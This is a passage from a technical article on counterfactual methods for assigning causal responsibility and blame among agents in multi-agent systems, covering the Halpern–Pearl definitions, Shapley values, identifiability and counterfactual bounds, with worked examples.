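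In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Halpern and Pearl's widely used definition lets an analyst hold the assassin's action fixed. It therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The new definition requires that the cause and its background conditions together contain nothing unnecessary. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice doesn't count as a cause. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any explanation that holds teammates' actions fixed when they would have reacted to a change.

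The researchers also changed the responsibility score. Under the older score, an assassin who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a responsibility of 1. Under the new score, both have a responsibility of 1, so an agent can't reduce its responsibility by having a policy that would cause the same harm later.

They compared the definitions on 250 episodes of a card game for two teams of two. The players followed programmed rules, so the results concern the definitions, not learned teamwork. One game that ended in a draw after five rounds had 19 explanations, each a minimal set of changes that would have turned the draw into a win. Which agent appeared more responsible depended on whether the responsibility score counted only distinct causes or also the alternative actions and background conditions.

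In at least half of the six-round games, two or more of the 12 actions counted as parts of causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition even though they failed the information-state test. Correcting such cases changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. These maximums don't show how much a typical explanation would change.

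### Responsibility under uncertainty

Sometimes an agent could have made a bad outcome less likely but couldn't have ruled it out. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two vehicles approaching an icy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. When braking, vehicle 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop, and vehicle 2 has a 60% chance. They avoid the crash if at least one of them stops.

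Suppose neither brakes. To divide responsibility, Mu and Najib fix the strategies of some vehicles and assume that the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely:

| Vehicles that keep their strategy of not braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley values are then 0.64 for vehicle 1 and 0.24 for vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The values sum to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 12% chance of a crash was unavoidable, and nobody is responsible for it.

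This improves on the degree of responsibility by accounting for what each agent was able to do and leaving out the risk that no agent could remove. But the calculation evaluates strategies, not one recorded crash. It doesn't use the crash to infer how slippery the road was, so it can't establish whether vehicle 1 would have stopped on that occasion. It also assumes that each agent's choice depends only on the current state, which excludes agents that rely on memory.

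### Different causal models, different answers

The wind in the fire example was an assumption, and the answer depends on it. In each of these models, water puts out 50% of fires and foam puts out 60%:

| What determines success | Chance that foam would have worked, given that water failed |
|---|---|
| The same wind affects water and foam | 20% |
| Unrelated chance events affect water and foam | 60% |
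| Foam works whenever water would fail, and in a few other cases | 100% |

No experiment can distinguish between these models, because nobody can spray the same fire under identical conditions with water alone and with foam alone. This is called the *identifiability problem*. More data would make the 50% and 60% estimates more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the last column.

An analyst of a trained team can often save the simulator's random numbers and reuse them in the replay. If the environment and policies are deterministic, the replay gives the right answer. Otherwise, the result depends on how the program uses the random numbers. Two programs with the same success rates can give different answers if one draws a single number for each fire and the other draws separate numbers for water and foam. Changing an action can also change the order in which the program draws numbers, so that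 later events get different numbers than they did in the original episode.

Researchers usually get a single answer by adding an assumption. The sepsis study assumes *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and raising the noise value never moves the outcome to an earlier place in that order. The shared-wind model has this property. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis tests with five other orders and reached similar conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions don't depend heavily on the choice of order, but all five versions still assume noise monotonicity.

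The card-game study uses a different assumption, the *Gumbel-max* model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) shows that this model's precise probabilities can be misleading. In a small example, the model gives two outcomes counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Other models fit the same data equally well, and depending on which one is used, each probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

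### The case for bounds

Instead of choosing one model, an analyst can report the lowest and highest answers from all the models that fit. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) provides a general way to calculate such bounds, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the system grows. Lally and colleagues found exact formulas for sequential decisions. Let $p$ be the probability of what actually happened, and $q$ the probability of the alternative outcome under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability is between

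$$\max\left(0,\frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\left(1,\frac{q}{p}\right).$$

For the fire, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, so the answer is between 20% and 100%. Lally and colleagues also propose two mild assumptions, one of which is that failing to observe a possible outcome can't make it more likely in the counterfactual. These assumptions narrow the range to between 20% and 60%.

Bounds are less useful when the environment is more random. In a fairly predictable grid world, their average width was 0.08 with both assumptions. In a noisier version it was 0.55, which is too wide to infer much about a single step, and the uncertainty builds up over an episode.

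Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also account for errors in estimating the probabilities from data. They used recorded episodes to estimate how much reward a better policy would earn, which was really 333:

| Source of the environment's probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
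|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Exact values | 249 | 387 |

Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves a wide gap, which comes entirely from not knowing the causal model.

Bounds can still support a useful explanation. The same paper looks for the fewest action changes that would have reached a target expected reward under every model within the bounds. In one grid-world episode that ended in a fire, most replays avoided the fire with one change, and over 60% reached the goal with two. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. If people will use an explanation to decide what to repair or who was at fault, a range that holds under every plausible model is safer than a precise number from one of them.

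These methods assume a single decision-maker. An analyst could treat a whole team as one agent that chooses joint actions, but five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions at every step. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining their decomposition with bounds, which would take more computation. The shares would probably be less certain than the total, because each share is a difference between quantities that are themselves known only within a range.

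### The cost for larger groups

Searching for actual causes is feasible only in small problems. The card-game study tried every possible alternative and limited each cause and its background conditions to four actions together. A game with 12 actions has 793 sets of up to four. Ten agents acting for 50 steps take 500 actions, which gives more than 2.5 billion sets of exactly four, not counting the alternatives to each action.

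Decomposing the effect of one chosen action takes less computation, since the analyst doesn't have to search for the action. Dividing the effect exactly among agents still requires Shapley values, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each replay also has to query the agents again in every new situation. In the grid world, running the language model took more than 90% of the time for each replay. The published tests had at most three agents and used 100 noise samples to estimate each effect.

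### Causal contribution and blame

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame with the example of a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew before acting.

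Triantafyllou and colleagues apply a similar idea to the sepsis episode. A clinician might reasonably be expected to predict how a treatment will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. Leaving out the AI's later responses would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action.

A trained agent's equivalent of knowledge is what it has observed. A drone that flies left because it can't detect a larger fire on the right may cause the loss of a building while making the best choice available to it. The counterfactual correctly shows that this choice was a cause, but the fault may lie with the drone's sensors or with a teammate that saw the fire and didn't signal. Even blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense leaves out intentions and the quality of the alternatives, which they consider necessary for moral judgements. Mu and Najib likewise say they are not trying to formalise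 moral responsibility.
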